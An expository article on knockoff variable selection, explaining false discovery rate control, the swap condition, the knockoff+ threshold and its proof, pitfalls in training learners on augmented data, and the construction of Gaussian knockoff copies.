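# Knockoff variable selection for interpreting black-box supervised models

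## Feature importance, false discoveries and the hypothesis being tested

Knockoff variable selection is a statistical method for finding which of many measured quantities an outcome depends on, while keeping the expected share of wrong picks below a level the analyst chooses in advance. A geneticist might use it to search hundreds of thousands of genetic variants for the few that are relevant to a disease. The method adds a synthetic "knockoff" copy of every input to the data and keeps an input only if it is clearly more useful for prediction than its copy. *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (Barber and Candès, 2014) introduced the method for linear regression, and *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) extended it to almost any prediction algorithm, including random forests and neural networks. Those algorithms often predict well but are hard to interpret,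 so a list of important inputs with an error guarantee is useful.

### Learners, fitted models and black boxes

Supervised learning starts from a table in which each row is one observation, such as a patient. The columns hold the *features* $X_1, \dots, X_p$ (age, blood pressure, a few thousand gene variants) and an *outcome* $Y$, such as whether the patient fell ill. A *learner* is an algorithm that takes such a table and produces a *fitted model*, a function that predicts the outcome from the features. Running the same learner on a new sample of patients produces a different fitted model. *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026), a paper on software for measuring feature importance, therefore distinguishes between importance analyses of one fitted model, of the learner, and of the process that generated the data. Knockoffs test a hypothesis about the data-generating process.

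*Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) introduced the random forest, a model made of many decision trees. Each tree applies a sequence of splits to an observation, such as whether age is above 60, to reach a prediction. The training algorithm grows each tree on a random resample of the rows and chooses each split from a small random subset of the features. The forest predicts the majority vote of the trees, or their average when the outcome is a number. A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to it. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the prediction error.

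Anyone can print out every split and every weight in these models, but no single split or weight shows whether, say, blood pressure matters, whereas one coefficient does in a linear regression. Such models are usually called *black boxes*, and Breiman described a forest as "impenetrable as far as simple interpretations of its mechanism go".

### Scores without a cutoff

Analysts commonly interpret black-box models with *importance scores*, numbers that describe how much each feature contributes to prediction. Gini importance, the default in most random forest software, adds up how much the splits on a feature improve the separation of the outcome classes, averaged over the trees. Permutation importance is how much worse the predictions become when one feature's values are shuffled. Gradient attributions, common for neural networks, measure how fast the prediction changes with a small change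 in a feature. SHAP divides a single prediction among the features by a rule from cooperative game theory, and analysts average the absolute values of these shares over many predictions to get an overall score.

These scores measure different things and can mislead in different ways. Loecher (2020), in *Unbiased variable importance for random forests*, used Titanic passenger data to show that Gini importance can rate an irrelevant ID number as important, while permutation importance does not. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, trained a random forest on 731 days of bike rentals and scored the 12 features by permutation and by refitting the forest without each feature in turn. Both methods ranked temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of the data in the top six, but in different orders.

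Permutation importance can also fail, by giving a positive score to a feature that has nothing to do with the outcome. In an example from Ewald and colleagues, the data contain such a feature and an exact duplicate of it, and the model predicts the difference between the two columns, which is always zero. Shuffling one column makes the two differ, so the predictions become noise and the expected squared error rises from 1 to 3.

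Even a score free of such defects only ranks the features and gives no cutoff between signal and noise. Janitza, Celik and Boulesteix (2015), in *A computationally fast variable importance test for random forests for high-dimensional data*, point out that the size of a score depends on the correlations in the data, the strength of the signal, the number of features and the settings of the forest, so no single threshold works everywhere. Some analysts keep the top 10%, but with 1,000 features of pure noise, that rule yields 100 "important" ones. Another rule of thumb takes the most negative score, which can only be due to chance, and treats its absolute value as the size of the noise. The cutoff then depends on a single score, which tends to become more extreme as features are added.

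### Counting mistakes

To choose a principled cutoff, the analyst must first decide which errors to limit. A feature that does not matter is called *null* (defined exactly below), and selecting one is a *Type I error*, or false discovery. If an analysis selects 20 features and 3 of them are null, its *false discovery proportion* (FDP) is 3/20, or 15%. If the outcome depends on 34 features in total, the analysis has found 17 of them, or half.

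Both figures would come out differently on another sample, so statisticians work with averages over repeated data sets. The *false discovery rate* (FDR) is the average FDP:

$$\mathrm{FDR} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\#\{\text{null features selected}\}}{\#\{\text{features selected}\}}\right],$$

with the fraction set to zero when the selection is empty. *Power* is the average share of the relevant features that the procedure finds. A procedure controls the FDR at a *target level* $q$ if its FDR is at most $q$ whatever the true relationship between features and outcome, within the procedure's assumptions. Control alone is cheap, because a procedure that never selects anything has an FDR of zero. The difficulty lies in having control and power together.

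Barber and Candès explain that if a procedure with an FDR of 10% makes 100 discoveries, we can expect at most about 10 of them to be false. This is a good interpretation as long as one remembers that the guarantee covers the average across data sets. An FDR of 10% could mean that one in ten discoveries is false in every data set, or that nine data sets give no false discoveries and a tenth gives only false ones, and the analyst cannot tell which case applies.

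The family-wise error rate, the probability of making even one false discovery, is a stricter alternative to the FDR. Burk and colleagues recommend it for confirmatory work and consider the FDR sufficient for exploration, where a few false discoveries among many true ones do little harm.

### What makes a feature null

"Does not matter" needs a definition that works without coefficients, since a forest or a network has none that belongs to a single feature. Candès and colleagues use conditional independence. Write $X_{-j}$ for all the features except $X_j$. Then $X_j$ is a *null feature* if

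$$Y \perp\!\!\!\perp X_j \mid X_{-j},$$

meaning that once the values of all the other features are known, the value of $X_j$ carries no further information about the outcome. This covers the whole distribution of the outcome, so a feature that affects only the spread of $Y$ and leaves its average alone is still relevant.

The definition is closely related to the *Markov blanket* of $Y$ in graphical models, which is the smallest set of features such that, given their values, $Y$ is independent of all the remaining features. Under mild conditions the Markov blanket is exactly the set of features that are not null, so selecting relevant features and recovering the blanket are the same task. The definition also agrees with older practice, since Candès and colleagues show that in a linear or logistic regression a feature is null exactly when its coefficient is zero, provided that no feature is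 perfectly predictable from the others.

A more familiar question is whether a feature is associated with the outcome when the other features are ignored. Statisticians call this marginal association. A feature can be marginally associated with the outcome without being relevant, or relevant without being marginally associated.

When a few features determine the outcome and many others merely correlate with them, each correlated feature predicts the outcome to some degree on its own. Given enough data, a test of marginal association will flag them all. Conditional on the features that determine the outcome, the others add no information, so they are null. Geneticists sometimes defend the marginal hits because correlated variants tend to sit close together on the genome, so a wrong variant still indicates the right region. Candès and colleagues agree that this is useful but object that it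 changes what the FDR means. The discoveries are then regions, but the error rate still counts individual variants, which can be badly misleading.

Conversely, a feature can be relevant by the conditional definition even if it is independent of $Y$ on its own. Suppose we flip two fair coins and let $Y = 1$ when exactly one shows heads, and $Y = 0$ otherwise. Whichever side the first coin shows, $Y$ is 1 with probability one half, because the second coin is equally likely to show heads or tails. The first coin alone therefore gives no information about $Y$, and by symmetry neither does the second. Together they determine $Y$, so both are conditionally relevant. Any method that examines features one at a time will miss both coins however much data it has, but a learner that uses features jointly may find them.

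The right question depends on how the answer will be used. Ewald and colleagues imagine a doctor with measurements of several biomarkers. The marginal question is the right one for finding out which biomarkers are associated with the disease. Deciding whether one more blood test is worth ordering on top of the others requires the conditional question, which is the one knockoffs address.

The conditional definition breaks down when features determine one another exactly. Candès and colleagues let $X_3 = X_1 - X_2$ and let the outcome depend on the sum $X_1 + X_2$. Any two of the three features suffice to compute that sum, so there are three smallest sufficient sets and no unique Markov blanket. Each feature is also computable from the other two, so all three are null under this definition. Adding even slight independent noise to $X_3$ fixes the problem, making $X_1$ and $X_2$ relevant while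 $X_3$ stays null.

An exact duplicate column causes the same problem, since each copy makes the other redundant. Breiman noticed that a forest gives two identical informative features the same high permutation importance, even though neither is relevant under the definition. Candès and colleagues regard such cases as a distraction, which is fair for exact relations. But near-duplicates are common in real data, and although the definition still works for them, the relevant feature is very hard to tell from its near-copy.

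### Why p-values are hard to get

The textbook approach uses p-values. A feature's p-value is the probability, if the feature is null, of a score at least as extreme as the observed one. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the standard method for FDR control since 1995, uses the p-values of all the features to set a cutoff for the chosen target level. It needs valid p-values, which require knowing how a null feature's score varies by chance.

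For linear regression with Gaussian noise and more observations than features, that distribution has an exact formula. In logistic regression, the standard linear model for yes-or-no outcomes, the usual p-values can be wrong even when observations outnumber features. Candès and colleagues simulated logistic regression with 500 observations and 200 features and computed these p-values for a null feature. A valid p-value falls below 5% in 5% of data sets, but theirs did so in about 17% when no feature mattered and about 19% when twenty others did. In the second case, values below 0.1% were more than twenty times too frequent. Increasing the number of observations and features in proportion did not help, as 5,000 observations with 2,000 features gave nearly the same figures. Because the distortion depends on the unknown coefficients of the other features, no fixed correction removes it.

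For random forests, Breiman and Adele Cutler proposed dividing a feature's average permutation importance by its standard error across the trees and treating the result as a normal z-score. Strobl and Zeileis (2008), in *Danger*, tried this on simulated data with five features, one of them relevant. The test became more powerful as they added trees, even though the user can choose any number of trees. With many observations and comparatively few trees, its power dropped to zero, although more data should make a test more powerful. They also could not say which hypothesis it tested, because shuffling a feature breaks its link with the other features as well as with the outcome.

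Simulation can replace the missing formula, but it can take a lot of computation. Janitza and colleagues describe one approach that grows 400 forests on shuffled versions of each feature, or 400,000 forests for 1,000 features. Their own test, which needs less computation, takes the zero and negative scores, which are probably noise, and mirrors them around zero to estimate the distribution of positive scores that noise would produce. They found that ordinary permutation importance does not satisfy the test's assumptions, so they modified the score. Knockoffs rely on a similar symmetry around zero, but obtain it by construction.

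A deeper obstacle also applies to any test of conditional independence, not only those based on forests. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that if such a test keeps its false-alarm rate below $\alpha$ for every continuous distribution, its chance of detecting any real dependence is also at most $\alpha$, which is no better than ignoring the data and rejecting at random with probability $\alpha$. By contrast, a simple shuffling test of marginal independence is always valid and can have real power.

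The difficulty comes from conditioning on the other features. If those features took only a few values, an analyst could group the rows that share the same values and test within each group. With continuous features, no two rows match, and the other features can fully account for a link between the tested feature and the response through differences too small for the sample to resolve.

Most practical tests of conditional independence have a weaker guarantee than Shah and Peters require, only that the error rate for each fixed distribution becomes correct as the sample size grows. Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, proved that for every such test there are dependences that it detects hardly more often than its false-alarm rate, however large the sample. Some of these tests do exceed that rate against every alternative, but the margin can be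 arbitrarily small.

Both papers note that exact tests exist if the analyst knows the distribution of a feature given the others. Candès and colleagues describe one, the conditional randomization test, which repeatedly draws fresh values for the column $X_j$ from its distribution given the other columns, recomputes the score, and counts how often the artificial column scores at least as high as the real one. This works with any learner and gives a valid p-value. But the learner must be retrained for every repetition and every feature, and many repetitions are needed because the p-values must be very small to remain significant after correcting for many features. Candès and colleagues judged the computation prohibitive with hundreds of thousands of features, even with a fast learner.

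### Where the method came from

Barber and Candès found a way to control the FDR without p-values in the classical linear model with at least as many observations as features. They compared each feature with its knockoff copy, using the copies to estimate how large a score can get by chance. Shuffling the rows is a simpler way to make copies, but it fails to control the FDR when features are correlated. In their simulation with 300 observations of 100 mutually correlated features, 30 of them relevant, shuffled copies gave an FDR of 45.61% over 1,000 trials at a target level of 20%, while knockoffs gave 12.29%. Null features pick up some signal from the relevant features they correlate with, but shuffled copies don't, so using them underestimates the noise.

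Their proof relied on the linear model. In a 2018 journal paper, Candès and colleagues reversed the assumptions. Their "model-X" version requires no assumptions about how the outcome depends on the features, but the *feature distribution*, the joint distribution of all the features, must be known. They write that they "merely shift the burden of knowledge". This trade-off works well where features are well understood and outcomes are not, as in genetics, or where there is plenty of data on the features without outcomes. On data from a British study of Crohn's disease, the new method made twice as many discoveries as the original analysis.

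Because the method assumes no model of the outcome, the importance scores can come from any learner that treats the original features and their knockoff copies alike. The learner needs to be trained only once, on a table containing both. Candès and colleagues mention random forest importances as one option and conclude that knockoffs can "improve the interpretability of complex black-box supervised/machine learning models". They make this claim in one sentence of a subsection on alternative scores and leave most of the possibilities to later work.

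## How the knockoff filter controls the false discovery rate

The knockoff filter starts from a table with $n$ observations, $p$ features and an outcome column, and from a target level $q$ that the analyst has fixed in advance. It has six steps:

1. Make a knockoff copy $\tilde X_j$ of every feature $X_j$, using only the features and never the outcome.
2. Put the copies beside the originals, which gives augmented data with $2p$ feature columns, and train a learner on them to predict the outcome.
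3. Compute an importance score for every column: $Z_j$ for original feature $j$ and $\tilde Z_j$ for its copy.
4. Combine each pair of scores into a knockoff statistic, for instance $W_j = |Z_j| - |\tilde Z_j|$, which is positive when the original has the higher score.
5. Compute a threshold $T$ from all the $W$ values together.
6. Select every feature with $W_j \ge T$.

Step 4 uses the difference between the two scores, but any function that changes sign when the scores are swapped will work. Candès and colleagues also mention the signed maximum, which is the larger of the two scores, with a plus sign if it belongs to the original feature and a minus sign if it belongs to the copy. When the two scores are equal, $W_j$ is zero, which is no evidence either way, so the filter does not select the feature.

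Comparing one feature with its copy gives little evidence, because a useless feature scores higher than its copy half the time. *Compound p-values for competition-based testing* (Lee, Barber and colleagues, 2026) points out that a p-value based on $k$ artificial controls can never be smaller than $1/(k+1)$. With one copy per feature that is 1/2, so the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would never select anything. The filter therefore pools all $p$ comparisons. Researchers who analyse mass spectrometry data were doing this before knockoffs existed. They pair every hypothesis with a decoy and use the number of decoy wins to estimate how many of the other wins are mistakes, as *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Competition* (Rajchert and Keich, 2022) describes.

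### The swap condition

For the pooling to work, a null feature and its copy must have equal chances. Two requirements on the copies ensure this. The copies must carry no information about the outcome beyond what the originals carry, which holds automatically if the analyst makes them without looking at $Y$. They must also satisfy the *swap condition*: for any subset $S$ of the features,

$$(X, \tilde X)_{\text{swap}(S)} \overset{d}{=} (X, \tilde X).$$

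The left side is the list of all original features and their copies after each feature in $S$ is swapped with its copy, and $\overset{d}{=}$ means "has the same distribution as". With two features and $S = \{2\}$, the condition is that $(X_1, \tilde X_2, \tilde X_1, X_2)$ has the same joint distribution as $(X_1, X_2, \tilde X_1, \tilde X_2)$.

If blood pressure and weight have a correlation of 0.4, the copy of blood pressure must also have a correlation of 0.4 with both weight and the copy of weight. Shuffled columns lose these correlations, so they don't meet this requirement.

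The swap condition allows copies to be exact duplicates of their original features, but then every $W_j$ is zero and the filter selects nothing. The condition protects against false discoveries, while power depends on making the copies as different from their originals as the condition allows.

The swap condition covers only features and copies. Once the outcome is in the table too, swapping a relevant feature with its copy does change the joint distribution, because the original carries information about $Y$ that its copy lacks. Swapping a null feature changes nothing. Candès and colleagues prove this as follows. The distribution of $Y$ given all originals and copies depends on the originals alone, since the copies add no information. If $X_1$ is null, the distribution of $Y$ does not depend on the value of $X_1$ either, once the other features are known, so putting the value of $\tilde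 X_1$ in its place makes no difference. The argument can then be repeated for the next null feature, and the next. Together with the swap condition, this means that for any set $S$ of null features,

$$([\mathbf X, \tilde{\mathbf X}]_{\text{swap}(S)},\, \mathbf y) \overset{d}{=} ([\mathbf X, \tilde{\mathbf X}],\, \mathbf y),$$

where the bold letters stand for the whole data table and the whole outcome column.

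### Why the signs of null features are coin flips

The remaining requirement concerns the scores. The *flip-sign property* says that swapping a feature with its copy in the data reverses the sign of that feature's $W$ and leaves every other $W$ unchanged:

$$W_j^{\text{swap}(S)} = -W_j \;\text{ for } j \text{ in } S, \qquad W_j^{\text{swap}(S)} = W_j \;\text{ for all other } j,$$

where $W_j^{\text{swap}(S)}$ is the statistic that the same procedure gives after each feature in $S$ has traded places with its copy.

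A learner satisfies it if the scores of two columns trade places whenever the columns do.

From these properties Candès and colleagues derive the lemma on which the whole method rests. *Given the sizes $|W_1|, \dots, |W_p|$, the signs of the null features' $W$ are independent fair coin flips.*

The signs of the $W$ values for $k$ null features behave like $k$ fair coin flips. Swapping any set of null features with their copies leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, and therefore the distribution of the $W$ values. By the flip-sign property, the swap also reverses the signs of exactly the chosen features' $W$ values. A list of $W$ values is therefore as probable as the same list with any choice of null signs reversed, so all $2^k$ patterns of null signs are equally likely.

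Under the lemma, a null feature can have a very large $|W|$, as long as its $W$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. The signs of the null features' $W$ are independent even when the features are strongly correlated. The argument does not require an accurate learner or more observations than features. A poor learner reduces power, because relevant features no longer stand out from their copies, but it does not make null features any more likely to score higher than their copies.

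### Estimating the number of false positives

Suppose the analyst selects every feature with $W_j \ge t$ for some fixed $t$. The false positives are the null features among them, and nobody can see which those are. But the number of null features with $W_j \ge t$ has the same distribution as the number with $W_j \le -t$, since each null feature with $|W_j| \ge t$ falls on either side with equal probability. Counting *all* the features with $W_j \le -t$ gives at least the second number. This leads to an estimate of the false discovery proportion that uses only visible quantities:

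$$\widehat{\mathrm{FDP}}(t) = \frac{\#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}}.$$

The estimate is too high if some relevant features lose to their copies, since the numerator counts those features too. Barber and Candès expect this to matter only when the signal is weak, because strong relevant features nearly always beat their copies.

The filter uses the smallest $t$ that keeps the estimate at or below $q$, which gives the longest list. There are two versions of the rule. In both, $t$ ranges over the nonzero values of $|W_j|$, and if no value qualifies, the threshold is infinite and the filter selects nothing. The plain *knockoff* threshold is

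$$T = \min\left\{t : \frac{\#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q\right\},$$

and the *knockoff+* threshold adds one to the count of negatives:

$$T_+ = \min\left\{t : \frac{\#\{j : W_j \le -t\} + 1}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q\right\}.$$

Barber and Candès proved that knockoff+ has an FDR of at most $q$ for any sample size. Plain knockoff has a weaker guarantee. It controls a *modified FDR*,

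$$\mathrm{mFDR} = \mathbb E\left[\frac{\#\{\text{null features selected}\}}{\#\{\text{features selected}\} + 1/q}\right] \le q.$$

With $q = 0.1$, the denominator of the modified FDR is the number of selected features plus 10. The extra 10 hardly matters for a list of 200 features but matters a lot for a short list. Suppose every feature is null. Half the time, the feature with the largest $|W|$ has a positive sign. At a threshold equal to that largest value, there is one positive and no negative, so the estimate is 0/1 and plain knockoff selects at least one feature. Everything it selects is false, so its FDR is at least 50% whatever the value of $q$. With $q = 0.1$, a list with one false feature counts as only 1/11, or 9%, in the modified FDR. *GGM knockoff filter* (2019), which applies knockoffs to networks of variables, notes more generally that the modified FDR is smaller than the FDR,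 so controlling it may not control the FDR.

In practice the two versions often behave alike. Candès and colleagues used plain knockoff in all their simulations, and the FDR exceeded the target only slightly, and only when power was extremely low. The safer version, knockoff+, is still the usual default. The main function of the R package knockoff, *knockoff filter*, uses knockoff+ with $q = 0.1$ unless the user changes these settings. According to the release notes of knockoff (2022), knockoff+ became the default in October 2017.

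The added 1 reduces the number of discoveries, so Rajchert and Keich studied smaller constants. They found that at $q$ = 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2, a smaller constant either leaves the selected list unchanged or lets the FDR exceed $q$ in some cases. Their example of this excess at $q = 0.1$ ranks the features in repeating blocks of eleven, each with eight relevant features followed by three null ones. In simulations at $q = 0.05$ with an added constant of 0.95, the FDR already exceeded $q$ with about 300 hypotheses.

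### A worked example

Take 15 features with these knockoff statistics, sorted by size:

9, 7.5, 6, 5, 4.2, 3.8, 3.1, −2.9, 2.5, 2.2, −1.7, 1.1, −0.8, 0.4, −0.3.

The table gives both ratios at each possible threshold up to 5.

| $t$ | $W \ge t$ | $W \le -t$ | Knockoff ratio | Knockoff+ ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 11 | 4 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| 0.4 | 11 | 3 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
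| 1.1 | 10 | 2 | **0.20** | 0.30 |
| 1.7 | 9 | 2 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| 2.2 | 9 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 2.5 | 8 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 2.9 | 7 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 3.1 | 7 | 0 | 0 | **0.14** |
| 3.8 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 4.2 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

At $q = 0.2$, plain knockoff stops at a threshold of 1.1, where the ratio of negatives to positives is 2/10, and selects ten features. At 2.2, the knockoff+ ratio is $2/9 \approx 0.22$, which is above the target, so knockoff+ continues to 3.1. No negatives remain there, so the ratio is 1/7 and knockoff+ selects seven features.

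The ratios do not fall steadily as the threshold rises. For knockoff+ they are lowest at 3.1 and then rise, because fewer features are selected while the added 1 stays. At $q = 0.1$ knockoff+ selects nothing, since its lowest ratio is 0.14. Even with no negatives, the ratio is 1 divided by the number of selected features, so knockoff+ must select at least $1/q$ features or none: five at $q = 0.2$, ten at $q = 0.1$, twenty at $q = 0.05$. Plain knockoff has no such minimum and would still select seven features at $q = 0.1$.

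### Why choosing the threshold from the data is allowed

The argument so far covers a fixed $t$, but the filter searches for a favourable $t$ using the same $W$ values, and a threshold can look favourable by chance. The proof for knockoff+ has to show that this search does not push the false discovery rate above its target.

Write $V^+$ for the number of null features with $W_j \ge T_+$, $V^-$ for the number with $W_j \le -T_+$, and $R$ for the number of selected features. When the list is not empty,

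$$\mathrm{FDP} = \frac{V^+}{R} = \frac{V^+}{1 + V^-} \cdot \frac{1 + V^-}{R} \le \frac{V^+}{1 + V^-} \cdot q.$$

The inequality holds because $V^-$ is at most the total number of negatives, and the threshold rule keeps the ratio of one plus that total to $R$ at or below $q$. It remains to show that $V^+/(1 + V^-)$ is at most 1 on average.

At a fixed threshold $t$, this follows from a calculation with coin flips. Suppose $N$ null features have $|W_j| \ge t$. Then $V^+$ and $V^-$ behave like the numbers of heads and tails in $N$ fair flips, and the average of heads/(1 + tails) is exactly $1 - 2^{-N}$. With two coins, the ratio is 0 for no heads, 1/2 for one head and 2 for two heads. These outcomes have probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so the average is 3/4. Without the added 1, the ratio would be infinite whenever there were no tails.

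To analyze the threshold that the filter chooses, we can raise $t$ from the bottom, so that features drop out one at a time, smallest $|W|$ first. When a null feature drops out, the probability that it is positive equals the fraction of the remaining null features, including itself, that are positive. If three positive and two negative null features remain, the ratio is 3/(1 + 2) = 1. With probability 3/5 a positive one drops out and the ratio becomes 2/3. With probability 2/5 a negative one drops out and the ratio becomes 3/2. The average is 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, so it has not changed. This holds for any other counts too, except that when no negative null features remain, the ratio can only fall.

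A *supermartingale* is a process whose average next value never exceeds its current value. By the optional stopping theorem, stopping such a process with a rule based only on what has happened so far cannot raise its average above its starting value. Knockoff+ uses a rule of this kind, stopping at the first threshold where the counts of remaining positives and negatives satisfy the inequality. The average of $V^+/(1 + V^-)$ at $T_+$ is therefore at most 1, and the FDR is at most $q$.

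The lecture notes *Multiple Testing* (Hemerik, 2026) write out Barber and Candès's proof, which is for a more general procedure called Selective SeqStep+. *Robust inference with knockoffs* (2018) replaces the supermartingale with a "leave-one-out" argument. For each feature, it considers the threshold that would result if $W_j$ were replaced by $|W_j|$. This threshold does not depend on the sign of $W_j$, so for a null feature the sign is still equally likely to be positive or negative once the threshold is known.

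Lee and colleagues connect the filter to the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which at first sight it avoids. Give every feature with a positive $W_j$ the number

$$\tilde p_j = \frac{1 + \#\{k : W_k \le -W_j\}}{p},$$

and give all other features a 1. Applying Benjamini–Hochberg to these numbers produces exactly the knockoff+ list. In the worked example, the feature with $W = 3.1$ gets 1/15, and the Benjamini–Hochberg cutoff for seven selections at $q = 0.2$ is $0.2 \times 7/15 = 1.4/15$, so it passes.

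These numbers are *compound* p-values, which are valid only in aggregate over the null features. The expected number of null features with $\tilde p_j \le t$ is at most $pt$, but an individual $\tilde p_j$ need not be a valid p-value. For example, a null feature that always had the largest $|W|$ would get 1/15 half the time. This aggregate bound alone does not guarantee exact FDR control. Lee and colleagues cite an example of independent compound p-values for which Benjamini–Hochberg has an FDR of at least 7/6 of its target. Knockoff+ does control the FDR because the signs of the null features' $W_j$ behave like independent fair coin flips.

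### What the learner must not do

The flip-sign property is the only thing the proof requires of the learner, so the FDR stays under control even if the learner overfits or assumes a linear relationship where there is none. Candès and colleagues note that an analyst can build prior beliefs about the features into a Bayesian model and keep the guarantee even if those beliefs are false. For example, an analyst who expects age to matter can make the learner favour it, as long as the knockoff copy of age gets the same treatment. The procedure must not use any information about which column of a pair is the original, a requirement that several common machine learning practices violate.

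A neural network begins training from random weights, so two runs on the same data give different scores, and the flip-sign property cannot hold exactly. It only needs to hold in distribution. If the program draws the starting weights for all input columns in the same way, swapping a feature with its copy swaps the distributions of their scores, and the null signs are still independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. The guarantee then averages over the random weights as well as over data sets. The guarantee can fail if the analyst tries ten random seeds and keeps the one that selects the most features, because that number depends on which columns are the originals. The analyst can safely choose the seed with the lowest prediction error on the augmented data, because that error doesn't depend on which columns are the originals.

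**Cross-validation and tuning.** Most learners have settings, such as tree depth or penalty strength, which analysts choose by cross-validation. They train on part of the data, measure the error on the rest, and keep the setting with the smallest error. Candès and colleagues stress that this must be done on the augmented data. Analysts can also compare a linear model with a random forest in this way and take the scores from whichever predicts better. If they tune on the original features and add the copies later, the chosen setting could change when an original and its copy are swapped. The resulting bias may well be small, because a penalty is only one number, but the proof of false discovery rate control no longer applies.

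Column order can favor the original features over their copies. The augmented table usually has all the originals on the left and all the copies on the right. If a tree-growing program searches the columns from left to right and keeps the first of two equally good splits, the original wins every tie with its copy. Ties are common when features take only a few values, as genetic variants do, and deep in a tree, where few rows remain and many columns split them identically. The same problem can arise with the lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero. Some programs fit it by updating one coefficient at a time from left to right, so if a feature and its copy are nearly identical, the original is updated first and takes most of the weight.

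The general result in Hemerik's notes shows how the FDR bound changes if null features have positive signs with probability $c$ instead of 1/2. The average of $V^+/(1 + V^-)$ is then at most $c/(1-c)$ instead of 1. With $c = 0.6$, the bound on the FDR rises from $q$ to $1.5q$, so a 10% target ensures only an FDR of at most 15%.

Software can remove the problem by randomising the columns. In the R package knockoff, the file *stats random forest* swaps the columns of each feature and its copy with probability one half before training the forest, then reverses the sign of $W$ for the swapped pairs. Any advantage of the left-hand column is then equally likely to help the original or the copy. The file *stats forward selection* contains the same swap. In the earlier package MFKnockoffs, *stats random forest* always puts the originals first. The Python package knockpy shuffles all $2p$ columns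 before fitting any learner, which a comment in the code says is to prevent violations of FDR control. Anyone who writes their own statistic, for instance to use a new kind of learner with the R package, has to add the randomisation themselves.

The knockoff release notes also list an August 2018 fix for incorrect statistics when a copy is identical to its original. Such pairs should have a $W$ of zero.

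If an analyst with very many features keeps only the most promising ones and then runs knockoffs on them with the same outcomes, the filter may no longer control the false discovery rate. Suppose there are 400 observations and 10,000 independent features, none of them relevant, and the analyst keeps the 100 features with the largest absolute correlation with the outcome. By chance alone, these absolute correlations are all above about 0.13. The knockoff copies have not been selected this way, so their absolute correlations with the outcome are typically around 0.03. If the importance score is the absolute correlation, a copy scores higher than its original in only about one in 200 pairs. Hardly any $W$ will be negative, so the filter at $q = 0.1$ will select nearly all 100 features, and every selection will be false.

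Screening on separate observations avoids this. In their analysis of Crohn's disease, Candès and colleagues had 377,749 genetic variants for 4,913 people. Many variants were almost interchangeable, so they grouped them into 71,145 clusters and chose one representative from each, using the outcomes of a random 20% of the people. To keep using those people's data afterwards, they made each copy identical to its original in those rows. Swapping identical values changes nothing, so the swapping argument still holds for the whole table. These rows cannot help separate an original from its copy, but they help the learner estimate the importance of everything else.

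It is also valid to copy all the features first and then drop features together with their copies, using a rule that treats each feature and its copy alike, such as one based on the larger of their correlations with the outcome.

### An average over data sets

When the copies and the learner both meet their conditions, the FDR, which is the average share of false discoveries over data sets, is at most $q$. The share in a particular list may exceed $q$ even when the procedure works as intended, as Thanasutives, Ke and Kawahara (2026) warn in *Data-driven sparse identification of governing PDEs*, which uses knockoffs to find the terms of physical equations.

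In the worked example, knockoff+ selected seven features at $q = 0.2$. Suppose the three with $W$ values of 4.2, 3.8 and 3.1 are null. Given their magnitudes, the chance that all three signs are positive is 1/8, which is not rare, and 43% of the selected features would then be false discoveries. The filter would still compute a ratio of 1/7.

Controlling the FDR gives only a weak guarantee about a single list. If the FDR is at most $q$, the probability that the false discovery proportion reaches some level $\gamma$ is at most $q/\gamma$, a result Hemerik sets as an exercise. With $q = 0.1$, the chance that half or more of the list is false is at most 20%. This bound holds for any procedure that controls the FDR, so the true probability for knockoffs may be much lower. Analysts who need a stronger guarantee for their own list can use methods that limit this probability directly, or that limit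 the chance of more than a few false discoveries. Candès and colleagues note that knockoffs can be adapted to do the latter.

Empty lists make the average harder to interpret because they count as having no false discoveries. Suppose only four features are relevant and the analyst runs knockoff+ at $q = 0.1$. Any nonempty list must then have at least ten features, so at least six of them, and at least 60% of the list, are false. The FDR is still at most 10%, so such lists can appear in at most one data set in six. If only a handful of features are likely to matter, a larger $q$ allows a shorter list. At $q = 0.25$, knockoff+ can return just the four relevant features.

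## Making the knockoff copies

The filter's guarantee depends on copies that satisfy the swap condition. If the features follow a known Gaussian distribution, a short formula produces copies that satisfy it exactly. For other features, several generators are available, but most produce copies that satisfy it only approximately.

### Gaussian features

Suppose the features are jointly Gaussian, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let $\Sigma$ be the matrix of their correlations. Candès and colleagues give the originals and copies together this distribution:

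$$(X, \tilde X) \sim \mathcal N(0, G), \qquad G = \begin{bmatrix} \Sigma & \Sigma - \mathrm{diag}(s) \\ \Sigma - \mathrm{diag}(s) & \Sigma \end{bmatrix}.$$

Here $\mathrm{diag}(s)$ is the diagonal matrix with entries $s_1, \dots, s_p$. The copy of feature $j$ has the same correlation with every other feature as feature $j$ does, and its correlation with feature $j$ is $1 - s_j$. Swapping a feature with its copy therefore leaves $G$ unchanged. Since a Gaussian distribution with mean zero depends only on its covariance matrix, the swap condition holds.

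To make the copies, the analyst takes each observed row $X$ and draws a Gaussian vector with mean and covariance

$$\mu = X - X\Sigma^{-1}\mathrm{diag}(s), \qquad V = 2\,\mathrm{diag}(s) - \mathrm{diag}(s)\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\mathrm{diag}(s).$$

The vector $s$ is the only free choice. With $s_j = 0$ the copy duplicates its original, and with $s_j = 1$ it is uncorrelated with it, which is best for power. But $G$ must be a possible covariance matrix, so no weighted sum of the $2p$ columns may have a negative variance. This holds when every $s_j$ is at least 0 and the matrix $2\Sigma - \mathrm{diag}(s)$ has no negative eigenvalue. (The eigenvalues of a covariance matrix are the variances of the data along its principal directions.)

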